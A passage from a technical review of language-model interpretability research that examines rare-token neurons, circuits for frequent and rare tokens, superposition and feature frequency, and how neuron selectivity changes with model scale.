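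None of the tested heads dominates, but this does not rule out selective routing, in which a head matters more for rare tokens, or for rare-token neurons, than for others. Testing for it would require the same ablations on common tokens and on other neurons, which neither paper reports. A head could also attend to the same positions for rare and common tokens but pass on different information. It is also unclear which layers Liu tested. The appendix refers to layers 20 to 30, but Pythia-410M has only 24 layers, and in GPT-2 XL those layers are in the middle of the model.

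It is therefore reasonable to hypothesise that these neurons are distributed rather than modular, but the tests could have missed a module. They are better evidence against the extreme case of an isolated cluster with one dedicated attention head.

### Heavy-tailed weights

The last kind of evidence comes from the neurons' weights. Heavy-Tailed Self-Regularization, a theory by Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, links useful learning to a few very large eigenvalues in a network's weight matrices. Liu and colleagues put the weight vectors of a group of neurons into the rows of a matrix $W$, calculated the eigenvalues of $WW^\top/d$, where $d$ is the number of hidden-state dimensions, and estimated how heavy their tail is from the largest $k$:

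$$\alpha=\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_k}\right]^{-1}.$$

A low exponent $\alpha$ means a heavy tail. For example, the eigenvalues 8, 4, 2 and 1 give $\alpha = 0.96$, while 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1 give $\alpha = 7.4$.

In the May study, the exponents for rare-token neurons ranged from 1.57 to 4.30, and those for random neurons from 6.37 to 9.33. The gap appeared in all five models and persisted through training after an initial phase. It is the clearest difference in either study. However, only three of the ten rare-token groups, all of them suppressing neurons in GPT-2 models, were below 2, the usual threshold for a heavy tail.

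Differences in length could explain part of the gap. If a group's weight vectors are at right angles, the eigenvalues are their squared lengths divided by $d$. Four such vectors with squared lengths in the ratio 8:4:2:1 have an exponent of 0.96 from their differences in length alone. Influential neurons may well include some with unusually long weight vectors, as entropy neurons do. Scaling all the weight vectors to the same length before calculating the exponent would show how much of the gap remains.

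### The claim about model size

According to the September study, specialisation becomes stronger as models grow. In Pythia, the dimension ratio of rare-token neurons falls with size, from 0.79 to 0.72, but in GPT-2 it rises from 0.77 to 0.81, which would mean less coordination in the larger model. The ratio for random neurons rises even more in GPT-2, so the gap between the two groups widens in both families.

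Other measures do not show the same trend. The gap in modularity is smaller in the largest model of each family than in the smallest. In the May study, which used a different measure of dimension, the gap between boosting and random neurons was 8 percentage points in GPT-2 Small, 3 in GPT-2 Large and 6 in GPT-2 XL. With so few models and no error ranges, these numbers can't establish a trend. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* reports that some neurons respond to more specialised kinds of document in larger Pythia models, which is not the same as responding to rarer tokens.

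### Confidence neurons in the plateau

Liu and colleagues compared rare-token neurons with random neurons, most of which barely affect predictions. Any group of influential neurons would probably differ from random ones in activation, weight length and connections. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether the differences come from specialisation in rare tokens or from influence in general.

Neurons that change a model's confidence could fill the plateau without being specialised in rare tokens. Rare tokens usually have a high loss. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a test that varies the frequency of words in matched sentences, found that sentences with rarer words had lower probabilities in every base model tested. If a neuron multiplies all logits by $1+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ small, the loss changes by about

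$$\Delta L\approx\varepsilon\,(L-H),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the prediction. This effect keeps growing as the loss rises. A neuron that only lowers the correct token's logit by $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by about $\varepsilon(1-p)$, which can never exceed $\varepsilon$.

In Kim's model, the average loss is 3.8 nats for frequent words and 10.2 for rare ones. With these losses and an assumed entropy of 3 nats, rescaling the logits by 1% changes the loss by 0.008 nats on a frequent word and 0.072 on a rare one, nine times as much. For the neuron that affects only the correct token, the change is just 2% larger on the rare word. Switching from frequent to rare tokens would therefore rank confidence neurons well above the others, which is consistent with the plateau.

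Token frequency neurons would benefit in a similar way. For example, suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, exactly matching their frequencies. A small push along the frequency direction then changes the loss 17 times as much when the rarest token is correct as when the most common one is.

This explanation is an inference that no published study appears to have tested. Liu and colleagues do not report how many plateau neurons are entropy neurons or token frequency neurons. The overlap would be easy to check, because Stolfo and colleagues had already examined the last MLP of Pythia-410M with the same kind of ablation and a C4 sample of 25,600 tokens.

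*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) offers some indirect support from GPT-2 Small. It describes 20 neurons in the model's last MLP as a system that responds when the next token is hard to predict. Four of them (584, 2123, 2378 and 2910) are also entropy neurons in Stolfo and colleagues' study. Neurons 584 and 2378 were active at largely the same positions, with an overlap of 0.89, where 1 means identical. Confidence neurons can therefore show the kind of coordination that Liu and colleagues attribute to rare tokens. Balogh also found that agreement among seven other neurons tracked the model's confidence even after controlling for token frequency.

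When Baroni and colleagues ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, entropy fell by more than 3% but the average loss changed by only 0.1%. This result need not count against the explanation, because the loss can change a lot on individual tokens even when its average barely changes. In a well-calibrated model, loss and entropy are equal on average, so the per-token changes in loss, $\varepsilon(L-H)$, largely cancel out. Liu and colleagues avoid this cancellation by taking the absolute change at each position before averaging.

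Controls with the same overall influence would be more informative than random neurons. Balogh makes a similar point about one of his own results. For each of 20 factual prompts, he identified the 20 neurons that most affected the answer. On average, 7.3 of them belonged to a set of 27 neurons he had already described, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. But both selections favour influential neurons, so the overlap would look less striking against a matched baseline. Another test of the plateau would be to repeat the ablations while holding the final rescaling fixed and restoring the logits along the frequency direction. If the plateau disappeared, confidence and token frequency neurons would account for it.

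### Replications and redundant neurons

No one appears to have independently replicated the finding of rare-token neurons. Liu is the first author of all three papers. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite the finding but study circuits instead of repeating the ablations.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal vectors into many features. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, 66.5% of the features devoted to a single token encoded tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency, and 27.8% encoded rarer tokens. Among the features that encoded several things at once, 52.9% encoded these rarer tokens. In that layer, rare tokens mostly share features instead of having their own. This differs from what Liu and colleagues found but doesn't contradict it, because they studied the last layer and the token a model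 is about to predict.

Single-neuron ablation can also overlook neurons that compensate for each other, a limitation that Liu acknowledges. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) show how large this effect can be in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that were often important for the same predictions, correcting for neurons that are important almost everywhere. They then tested the groups by ablating them, and by keeping them while ablating nearly all the other neurons in the same layers.

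One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, favours words that begin with a vowel when the previous word is "an". Ablating the other neurons in those layers, except a few that are nearly always important, left predictions close to the original, with a KL divergence of 0.06. Also removing any one of the six left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, but removing all six raised it to 4.56. A ranking based on single ablations in this setting would therefore have put all six near the bottom. Redundancy varies widely between groups. In another group, which copies names from the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

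Shilov and colleagues left out the last two layers, where the effects on a prediction seemed to be spread over more neurons. Liu and colleagues studied the last layer but ablated its neurons only one at a time. It is therefore still unknown how much a whole plateau group contributes to predicting rare tokens, and whether it contributes just as much to predicting common tokens.

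## Whether rare and frequent tokens use different circuits

Rare tokens might also take a different route through the whole model, which single-neuron ablations in the last layer could not show. Researchers look for such routes by extracting circuits, which are sets of connections between a model's components that can reproduce most of its performance on a task. Bayat Makou and colleagues found different but largely interchangeable circuits for tokens of different frequencies.

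A model might use different circuits for rare and frequent tokens because it can memorise what usually follows a common token but has to rely on context for a token it has hardly seen. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) builds this contrast into a simplified task in which common tokens have a usual successor and no rare token appears twice.

### How circuit discovery works

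The components in these circuits are attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Each component takes as input a hidden state that contains the outputs of earlier components, so almost any two components could be connected. Pythia-410M has 80,581 of these possible connections.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used an automated method called ACDC, which starts with all connections and tries to remove them one at a time. It needs a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt that lacks the information needed for the task. To remove a connection, ACDC replaces the signal it carries with the signal from the corrupted prompt. If $D(C)$ is the KL divergence between the full model's prediction and the prediction with only the connections in $C$ intact, ACDC discards connection $e$ when

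$$D(C\setminus\{e\})-D(C)<\tau .$$

A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit that reproduces the model less exactly.

If two connections carry the same information and either is enough, removing the first changes almost nothing, so ACDC discards it. The second is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. A slightly different set of prompts could reverse the choice, even though the model is the same.

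Copying has a lot of this redundancy. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 of them in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters.

### Circuits for four frequency bands

The study uses a copying task that Niu, Dutta and colleagues introduced in *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025). A prompt might begin "harbour lemon twist cabin onion violet", continue with ten unrelated words and end with "harbour lemon twist cabin onion". The model should predict "violet". The corrupted prompt replaces the last five words with random ones, so nothing repeats.

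Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits from five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, under five prompt conditions. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, and the bands are matched for word length. The fifth condition, the control, draws words from all four bands in proportion to frequency. The researchers extracted three circuits per condition in each model, each from newly sampled prompts, for a total of 75.

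The lowest of the four bands covers tokens that occur 1.3 to 4.5 times per million, and the highest covers those that occur 54 to 186 times. Even the rarest token in the main comparison appeared more than 380,000 times in the training text, so the study provides little evidence about tokens that a model has barely seen.

The table compares the circuits. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The last column measures transfer and is explained below.

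| Model | Connections, lowest band | Connections, highest band | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 389 | 419 | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 1,451 | 1,331 | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 3,976 | 3,296 | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 967 | 847 | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,567 | 2,024 | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

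In the four larger models, the circuits for the lowest frequency band had 9% to 27% more connections than those for the highest. These differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but each average comes from only three circuits. Circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. This difference was reliable in every model, though small compared with the variation between repeated extractions from one band.

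### Structural and functional specialisation

These differences are structural, because they concern which connections ACDC keeps. Functional specialisation would require a circuit to work better on the tokens used to find it than on other tokens. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialisation" for structural differences without matching functional ones.

Their first test was to run each circuit on tokens from the other bands. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower bands were 92.1% accurate on tokens from the two higher bands, while circuits from the higher bands were only 71.7% accurate on tokens from the lower ones. The lower-band circuits even did slightly better on common tokens than the common tokens' own circuits, which averaged 90.7%. So rather than being specialised, the larger circuits probably contain most of what the smaller ones need, plus some connections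 that help with harder inputs.

To measure transfer more precisely, the researchers started from the universal core, the connections found in all five conditions. They added further connections from one band's circuit and compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the average gain on the others:

$$\text{transfer}=\frac{\text{average gain on the other bands}}{\text{gain on the same band}}.$$

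In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the same band and by 73.3 points on the others, so transfer was 97%. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 point.

The paper describes the added connections as specific to one band, but in all five models the gains on the same band match the gap between the universal core and the complete circuit. The test therefore probably added every connection outside the core, including those shared by several bands. It shows that whole circuits transfer well, but it does not isolate the connections found for only one band. Other results suggest that these single-band connections contribute little, since they had practically no accuracy on their own and circuits worked almost as well without them.

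The universal core alone recovered 71% of the circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. When the researchers instead kept the connections in each circuit that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, they recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.

"At least three of five" is a loose definition of "shared", though. The control samples tokens by frequency, so most of them are common, and a connection found only for the control and the two higher bands would count as shared even if rare tokens never used it. The shared cores of different bands also differed, with an average overlap of 0.66 in Pythia-1.4B. The result shows that connections unique to one band are unnecessary, but not that all bands use exactly the same set.

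A small advantage on the same band remained, between 1.6 and 2.9 percentage points in each model. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the way they removed connections, because it disappeared when they replaced the signals with zeros. But using zeros almost completely disabled the three largest models, which left little accuracy to compare. When they used average signals instead, the advantage in those models rose to 5 to 7 points, but was not statistically significant. A weak form of specialisation therefore remains possible.

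### Swapping hidden states

In another test, the researchers ran the full model, rather than the extracted circuits, on two prompts and replaced the hidden state at the last position of one with that of the other. In the four larger models, the prediction switched to the second prompt's answer in at least 94% of cases. Whether the prompts came from the same band made almost no difference.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. In Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the researchers swapped the hidden state after the last layer, where it alone determines the prediction, so the swap was bound to transfer the answer however the model had computed it. In Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, two layers came after the swap. The test shows that those two layers can use a state from either band, but not that earlier layers computed both states in the same way.

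### How the evaluation can hide missing connections

Many circuit studies evaluate whole components instead of individual connections. If a circuit contains even one outgoing connection from an attention head, they leave all of that head's outgoing connections intact. Information can then travel along connections that the discovery method rejected.

Keeping all of a component's outgoing connections, rather than only the selected ones, greatly inflates accuracy. The universal core of Pythia-1.4B was 12.4% accurate with only its selected connections intact and 97.4% accurate with all outgoing connections from the same components intact, a difference of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M, the difference was 22 points. Evaluating whole components would have made the universal core look almost complete and hidden the fact that different sets of connections can perform the same function.

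### Repeated extractions and other checks

Repeated extractions from the same frequency band show that a circuit's exact connections matter little. In Pythia-1.4B, 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits from a band. Yet across the five models, circuits were 99% to 102% as accurate on prompts from another extraction as on their own. Circuits from a second, gradient-based discovery method had largely different connections, and they also had no consistent advantage on prompts from their own band.

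The copying heads were more stable. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attended strongly to the answer belonged to the universal core. This is good evidence that the main copying mechanism is shared.

To check that their method could detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether to copy from the prompt or recall an answer memorised in training. Ablations confirmed that six models used attention for copying and MLPs for recall. In these models, circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits extracted repeatedly under the same rule, and transfer between rules was about −6%. The method can therefore detect a clean split between attention and MLPs, but a difference between rare and common tokens would probably be subtler.

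The researchers also repeated the main comparisons on a grammatical task. Given "The curtains near the scaffold", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Transfer between the three length-matched bands was 94% to 99%, and Pythia-410M was the only model with a significant same-band advantage, which was 1.9 percentage points. Circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger, so the size difference in the copying task may not extend to other tasks.

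The copying study had an estimated 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. This estimate assumes that the 15 comparisons per model are independent, although they come from only three sets of prompts. A large functional difference between these bands is unlikely, but the study could have missed a small one.

### Why copying can still be worse for rare tokens

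Catherine Olsson and colleagues, who described induction heads in 2022, argued that these heads continue a repeated pattern whatever tokens it contains. Niu and colleagues, however, found that copying accuracy fell as the tokens became rarer in all ten Pythia models, with a correlation of −0.76 in Pythia-12B. They roughly estimated a token's frequency from its position in the tokeniser's vocabulary, since byte-pair encoding adds common tokens first.

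The gap was largest early in training. At step 1,000, Pythia-12B copied common tokens much better than rare ones. By steps 2,000 to 4,000 the gap had shrunk, but it never disappeared.

Frequency may not explain all of this, because word fragments and symbols may be harder to copy for other reasons. Common whole words were easier to copy than tokens from any part of the vocabulary, even the most frequent part. When Bayat Makou and colleagues compared only lowercase words of matched length, the four larger models were at least 92.9% accurate in every frequency band. Pythia-1.4B still had an error rate of 4.1% in the lowest band, compared with 0.6% in the highest.

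Shorter prompts widened the gap. When the prompt was four words followed by a repeat of the first two, Pythia-1.4B correctly predicted the third word 87% of the time for the highest frequency band and 69% for the lowest, a gap of 18 percentage points. Adding two examples of copying at the start of the prompt reduced the gap to 2 points. When the tokens in those examples were scrambled, the gap was 21 points.

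A shared circuit can produce such gaps. For example, if induction heads always raise the repeated token's logit by 8, a common token that starts 3 below its strongest competitor ends 5 above it, and the model predicts it correctly. A rare token that starts 9 below ends 1 below, so the model predicts the competitor instead. A general bias towards common tokens, such as the one outlier dimensions provide, could create this difference in starting logits, but neither study tested this explanation.

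Rare tokens also take more layers to process. Bayat Makou and colleagues translated the hidden state after each layer into a prediction and recorded the layer at which it settled on the model's final prediction. In Pythia-1.4B, this happened about seven layers later for the lowest frequency band than for the highest. They did not find the cause, though late MLP blocks contributed slightly more to predicting rare tokens.

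Tests of copying random words may also miss part of what models do with ordinary text. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy tokens from heads that copy meanings. Ablating the token-copying heads made several models paraphrase a text instead of repeating it. Random sequences have little meaning to copy, so these tests could miss a different effect of frequency on the meaning-copying heads.

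### What this means for rare-token neurons

Shared circuits are compatible with the finding that some neurons matter most for rare tokens, because each MLP block is a single component in these circuits. The block's connections to other components would be the same whether rare and common tokens used the same neurons inside it or different ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test for specialisation among features inside a component.

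In a separate analysis, they found that 62% to 68% of MLP neurons received measurably different inputs for different bands, but they did not ablate these neurons to see whether the differences affected predictions.

ACDC also keeps or removes each connection at all positions in the prompt at once, so the circuits for rare and common tokens would look the same even if the tokens used a connection at different positions. A gradient-based follow-up found slight differences of this kind but did not test whether they affected accuracy.

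The tasks differ too. Liu and colleagues ablated neurons while models predicted ordinary web text, where predicting a rare token may depend on facts or phrases learned in training. In the copying task, the answer is already in the prompt. A model could use one copying circuit for all words and still rely on particular neurons to recall rare ones.

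## How feature frequency and model size affect neuron selectivity

Language models respond to far more properties of text, called features, than they have dimensions or neurons. Examples of features are "the current token is *harbour*", "the subject is plural" and "this is JavaScript". A feature's frequency is the share of positions in the text where it applies.

Feature frequency and token frequency can be very different. JavaScript is rare in most training text but consists largely of common tokens, such as brackets and full stops. Plural subjects are common, even though most individual plural nouns are rare. A neuron that responds to a rare feature therefore doesn't necessarily respond to rare tokens.

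### A toy model of superposition

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied how feature frequency affects superposition, the overlap between feature vectors in a model with more features than dimensions. They used a small artificial network adapted from one that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022.

Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$, in which case its number is a random value between 0 and 2. Otherwise its number is 0. The network compresses the list into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ much smaller than $n$, and then tries to reconstruct it:

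$$h = W^\top x, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b), \qquad L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - x\rVert^2 .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Row $W_i$ of the weight matrix is the vector for feature $i$. If only feature $i$ is present, with a value of 1, then $h = W_i$ and the output for any other feature $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)$, which should be zero. If the biases are zero, the reconstruction is perfect when $W_i$ has length 1 and is at right angles to all the other vectors. But at most $m$ nonzero vectors can be at right angles to each other in $m$ dimensions.

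In weak superposition, the network represents roughly the $m$ most frequent features with vectors of length 1, and the vectors for the rest shrink to zero. In strong superposition, every feature has a nonzero vector, and these vectors overlap.

Liu and colleagues switched between the two regimes by changing weight decay while keeping the feature frequencies fixed. Strong decay shrank the vectors of rare features to zero. Negative weight decay, which pushes every vector towards length 1, kept all the features. This worked for frequency distributions ranging from completely even to steeper than Zipf's law. Weight decay therefore determines whether this network drops any features, and when it does, the rarest go first.

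### How the loss depends on frequency

In weak superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network ignores. If it reconstructs the top $m$ features perfectly, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{4}{3}\sum_{i>m} p_i ,$$

where 4/3 is the average squared value of a feature that is present. For 50,000 features with idealised Zipf frequencies, and one feature present on average, the loss would be 0.46 with 1,000 dimensions and 0.38 with 2,000. Doubling the width reduces it by 18%. If all features were equally common, doubling the width would reduce the loss by only 2%. For frequencies proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the loss falls as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$.

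In strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps. For $\nu$ vectors of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap (the absolute value of the dot product) cannot be smaller than

$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu-1)}} .$$

For 50,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, $\kappa$ is about 0.031, so every pair of vectors can be within two degrees of perpendicular. When there are many more vectors than dimensions, $\kappa$ is close to $1/\sqrt m$. All overlaps can equal this minimum only if there are at most $m(m+1)/2$ vectors, which is about 500,000 in 1,000 dimensions.

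These overlaps are small, but if all of them were 0.031, the squared overlaps between one vector and the other 49,999 would total 49. Without the ReLU, a single active feature would produce an error far larger than the feature itself. A bias of −0.031 removes this interference when the active feature has a value of 1. The network then outputs 0.969 for that feature and 0 for the others, so the squared error is about 0.001, or $1/m$. Doubling the width would roughly halve this error.

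In their largest networks, with 10,240 features, Liu and colleagues fitted the loss as proportional to $m^{-\alpha_m}$. In strong superposition, the exponent $\alpha_m$ was 1.01 when feature frequencies fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 when they followed a power law and 0.89 when they fell in a straight line. For power laws in general, the results were close to

$$\alpha_m \approx \max\{1,\ 2(\alpha-1)\},$$

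so the frequency distribution affects the exponent only if it is considerably steeper than Zipf's law. This rule summarises the experiments, and the researchers did not derive it from a full solution of the model.

Frequency still affects the geometry in strong superposition. The most frequent features had vectors longer than 1 with small overlaps, while rare features had slightly shorter vectors that overlapped more. The first group contained roughly $m^2/2$ features, or all of them if there were fewer than that.

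### Evidence from language models

Liu and colleagues then analysed the output embeddings of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models, treating each token as one feature. They concluded that these models are in strong superposition because no output vector had zero length, and because the average squared overlap between vectors and the width-dependent part of the loss both fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model width. The fitted exponent for the loss was 0.91.

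Vector length is weak evidence of what a model has learned about a token. Liu, Sun and colleagues found ordinary output vectors even for most of the tokens whose input vectors had shrunk almost to zero, so a non-zero output vector does not show that the model has learned anything useful about the token. They suggest that softmax may keep unimportant vectors from vanishing, because a model can reduce a token's probability by pointing the token's output vector away from the hidden states.

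Random vectors in $m$ dimensions also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so overlaps of this size are not specific to trained models. A component shared by all the vectors would instead keep the overlaps large at any width. In the 125-million-parameter model that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained with Adam, for example, the length of the mean vector was 82% of the vectors' average length. If all the vectors had the same length, their average squared overlap would be at least 0.45. A shared component in an untied output embedding does not change predictions, so it would make more sense to subtract the mean before measuring overlaps.

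The loss exponent is more informative, but wider models also tend to have more layers. The fit also includes a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and dataset. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent close to 1 in all the datasets, so these models provide no evidence about other distributions. The finding that the frequency distribution hardly matters comes only from the toy model.

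### An exact result for pairs of tokens

Frequency matters much more in a language model simple enough to solve exactly. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a model that predicts the next token from the current one. Each token has a fixed random vector with $N$ coordinates, and training adjusts only the linear map from these vectors to predictions. The theory assumes Zipf-like token frequencies and a squared-error loss. It also assumes that the squared next-token probabilities have the same sum for every current token.

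With unlimited training text, the share of the avoidable error that remains is $N\nu$, where $\nu$ is the solution of

$$N = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{p_i}{p_i+\nu}$$

for a vocabulary of $d$ tokens. Each term in the sum is the share of the error after token $i$ that the model removes. A token with frequency $\nu$ gets half of the possible benefit, much more frequent tokens get nearly all of it, and much rarer ones get almost none.

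Enoch and Dohmatob measured a Zipf exponent of 0.944 in a collection of web text with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. With these values and 1,000 coordinates, the equation gives $\nu = 0.00058$. The model would remove 99% of the avoidable error in its predictions after the most frequent token, half after the 147th and 2% after the 10,000th. Overall, 58% of the avoidable error would remain. Doubling the number of coordinates to 2,000 would reduce that share only to 50%, whereas under the strong-superposition rule it would halve from 58% to 29%.

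For Zipf exponents above 1, the equation gives an error proportional to $N^{-(\alpha-1)}$, as in weak superposition, even though every token in this model has a non-zero vector and the vectors overlap. The error probably scales this way because the linear readout cannot filter out many small overlaps as the ReLU does. The best fit therefore gives up accuracy on rare tokens to predict common ones well. The vectors are also random, so training cannot arrange them to reduce interference. Real language models learn their vectors and use softmax, so neither simplified model establishes how strongly their loss depends on frequency.

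### Neurons that recur across models

Superposition concerns directions in the hidden state, and a feature with its own direction may not have its own neuron. One way to look for features with dedicated neurons is to train several models independently and check which neurons recur, since the models are unlikely to mix unrelated features in the same way.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting values. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted a baseline, calculated by replacing the other model's neurons with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer. They called a neuron universal if the remaining correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253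 of 98,304 neurons qualified, about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, but 4.2% in GPT-2 Small.

Universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that respond to uncommon features. But these features often involve common tokens. One neuron was active when the previous token contained a comma, another in medical text, and others for tokens beginning with a particular letter. How often a neuron is active is therefore weak evidence of how common individual tokens are.

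*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* extends the comparison to language models from different families with up to about 30 billion parameters. The researchers ran pairs of similarly sized models on about 10 million tokens. Because the models split text differently, they averaged activations over stretches of text that start and end at token boundaries in both models. They use the term Rosetta neurons for a pair of neurons, one from each model, that are each other's closest counterparts.

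The number of matches grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling the number of neurons therefore increases matches by about 40% to 60%, so a smaller share of neurons is matched. This growth did not appear in untrained models, or in trained models when the text positions were shuffled for one model in the pair.

Across model families, larger models may also have been trained more or differently. To control for this, the researchers compared two Pythia runs at each of five sizes, all trained on the same number of tokens at each step.

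| Model | Neurons | Matches at step 1,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 25,000 | Step 143,000 | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3,072 | 254 | 194 | 513 | 517 | 16.8% |
| Pythia-31M | 6,144 | 630 | 704 | 784 | 778 | 12.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 12,288 | 417 | 1,072 | 1,394 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 5,192 | 2,905 | 3,186 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 98,304 | 9,770 | 3,787 | 5,154 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

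From step 25,000 on, the exponent stayed at 0.68 or 0.69. Model size therefore changes the matched share even when the data distribution and amount of training are the same. The high counts at step 1,000 in the two largest models remain unexplained.

The final share of matched neurons in Pythia-410M is about four times what Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium, which has the same number of neurons, but the two studies define a match differently. Two neurons can be each other's closest counterparts and still have a low correlation, so the lists may include neurons that are only loosely similar.

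### Selectivity and model size

Matched neurons also become more selective in larger models. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* compares each neuron's output vector with the output vectors of all tokens and calculates the excess kurtosis of the similarities. This is near zero when the similarities follow a bell curve and high when a few tokens stand out. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, average excess kurtosis rose with model size for matched neurons but remained low for the others. A second measure, based on how unevenly a neuron responds across inputs, showed the same pattern in Pythia.

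High kurtosis shows that a neuron's output makes a small set of tokens more or less likely, but those tokens can be common or rare. It also doesn't show whether the neuron matters for the model's predictions. To test this, the researchers set 2,672 matched neurons in Pythia-160M, 7% of the total, to zero. This damaged predictions much more than zeroing the same number of unmatched neurons in the same layers. They did not report the damage separately for rare and common tokens.

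The researchers also collected the 20 passages that most strongly activated each matched neuron and compared their sources with the makeup of the text. In larger Pythia models, more of these passages came from code and mathematics, which made up 12% and 3% of the tokens. Randomly chosen unmatched neurons showed no consistent shift. One matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B was highly selective for JavaScript. Ranking functions in six programming languages by its activation recovered the JavaScript ones almost exactly, with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. An unmatched neuron that had also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09.

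With the training mixture held constant, this is evidence of specialisation in uncommon kinds of text, not in rare tokens. Neither the rare-token neurons of Liu, Wang and Li nor Abrahao's variance shares for hidden states show a consistent trend with model size.

### The capacity model

The researchers explain both the growth and the rising selectivity with a model of limited capacity. They rank features by importance $w_r$, which falls with rank as $r^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$. Each feature has an isolation score $s_r$, which compares the feature's signal in its best neuron with the interference from everything else in that neuron. A network with $N$ neurons distributes isolation so as to

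$$\text{maximise } \sum_r w_r\ln(1+s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \leq cN,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a badly mixed feature brings more benefit than purifying an already clean one. The best allocation is

$$s_r = \max\left\{\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1,\ 0\right\}.$$

Features ranked below the cut-off $r_0$ get no neuron of their own, but the network can still represent them through combinations of neurons.

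Suppose $\beta = 2$ and a neuron has a match in another model when its feature has an isolation score of at least 3. With a cut-off of $r_0 = 10$, the first feature has a score of 99, the fifth has 3 and the tenth has 0, so five features have matching neurons. Raising the cut-off to 20 requires about 4.5 times as many neurons. The number of matches doubles to ten, and the fifth feature's score rises to 15. A larger network therefore has more matched neurons, and they are more selective, but they make up a smaller share of all its neurons.

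In general, the number of matches grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 would correspond to values of $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. If importance were simply token frequency, $\beta$ would be close to 1 and the number of matches would grow almost in proportion to the number of neurons.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* defines a feature's importance as its value for reducing the loss, which depends on its frequency, how well it predicts the text and its relevance to the task. The model therefore doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. A rare marker that almost determines the next word could rank above a common feature that helps little with prediction. The researchers did not measure importance directly, so almost any exponent below 1 would fit some value of $\beta$. Their matching method recovered the predicted exponents in simulations,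 but they had built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated neurons. These simulations test the matching method but don't show whether real training allocates neurons in this way.

Several families of image models had exponents in the same range of about 0.5 to 0.7, although they have no word tokens. This is another reason not to equate importance with token frequency, though uneven frequencies of visual features could still play a role. However, DINOv3, an image model with an extra training constraint on its internal representations, showed no clear growth in matches with model size.

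### Fewer neurons for the same behaviour

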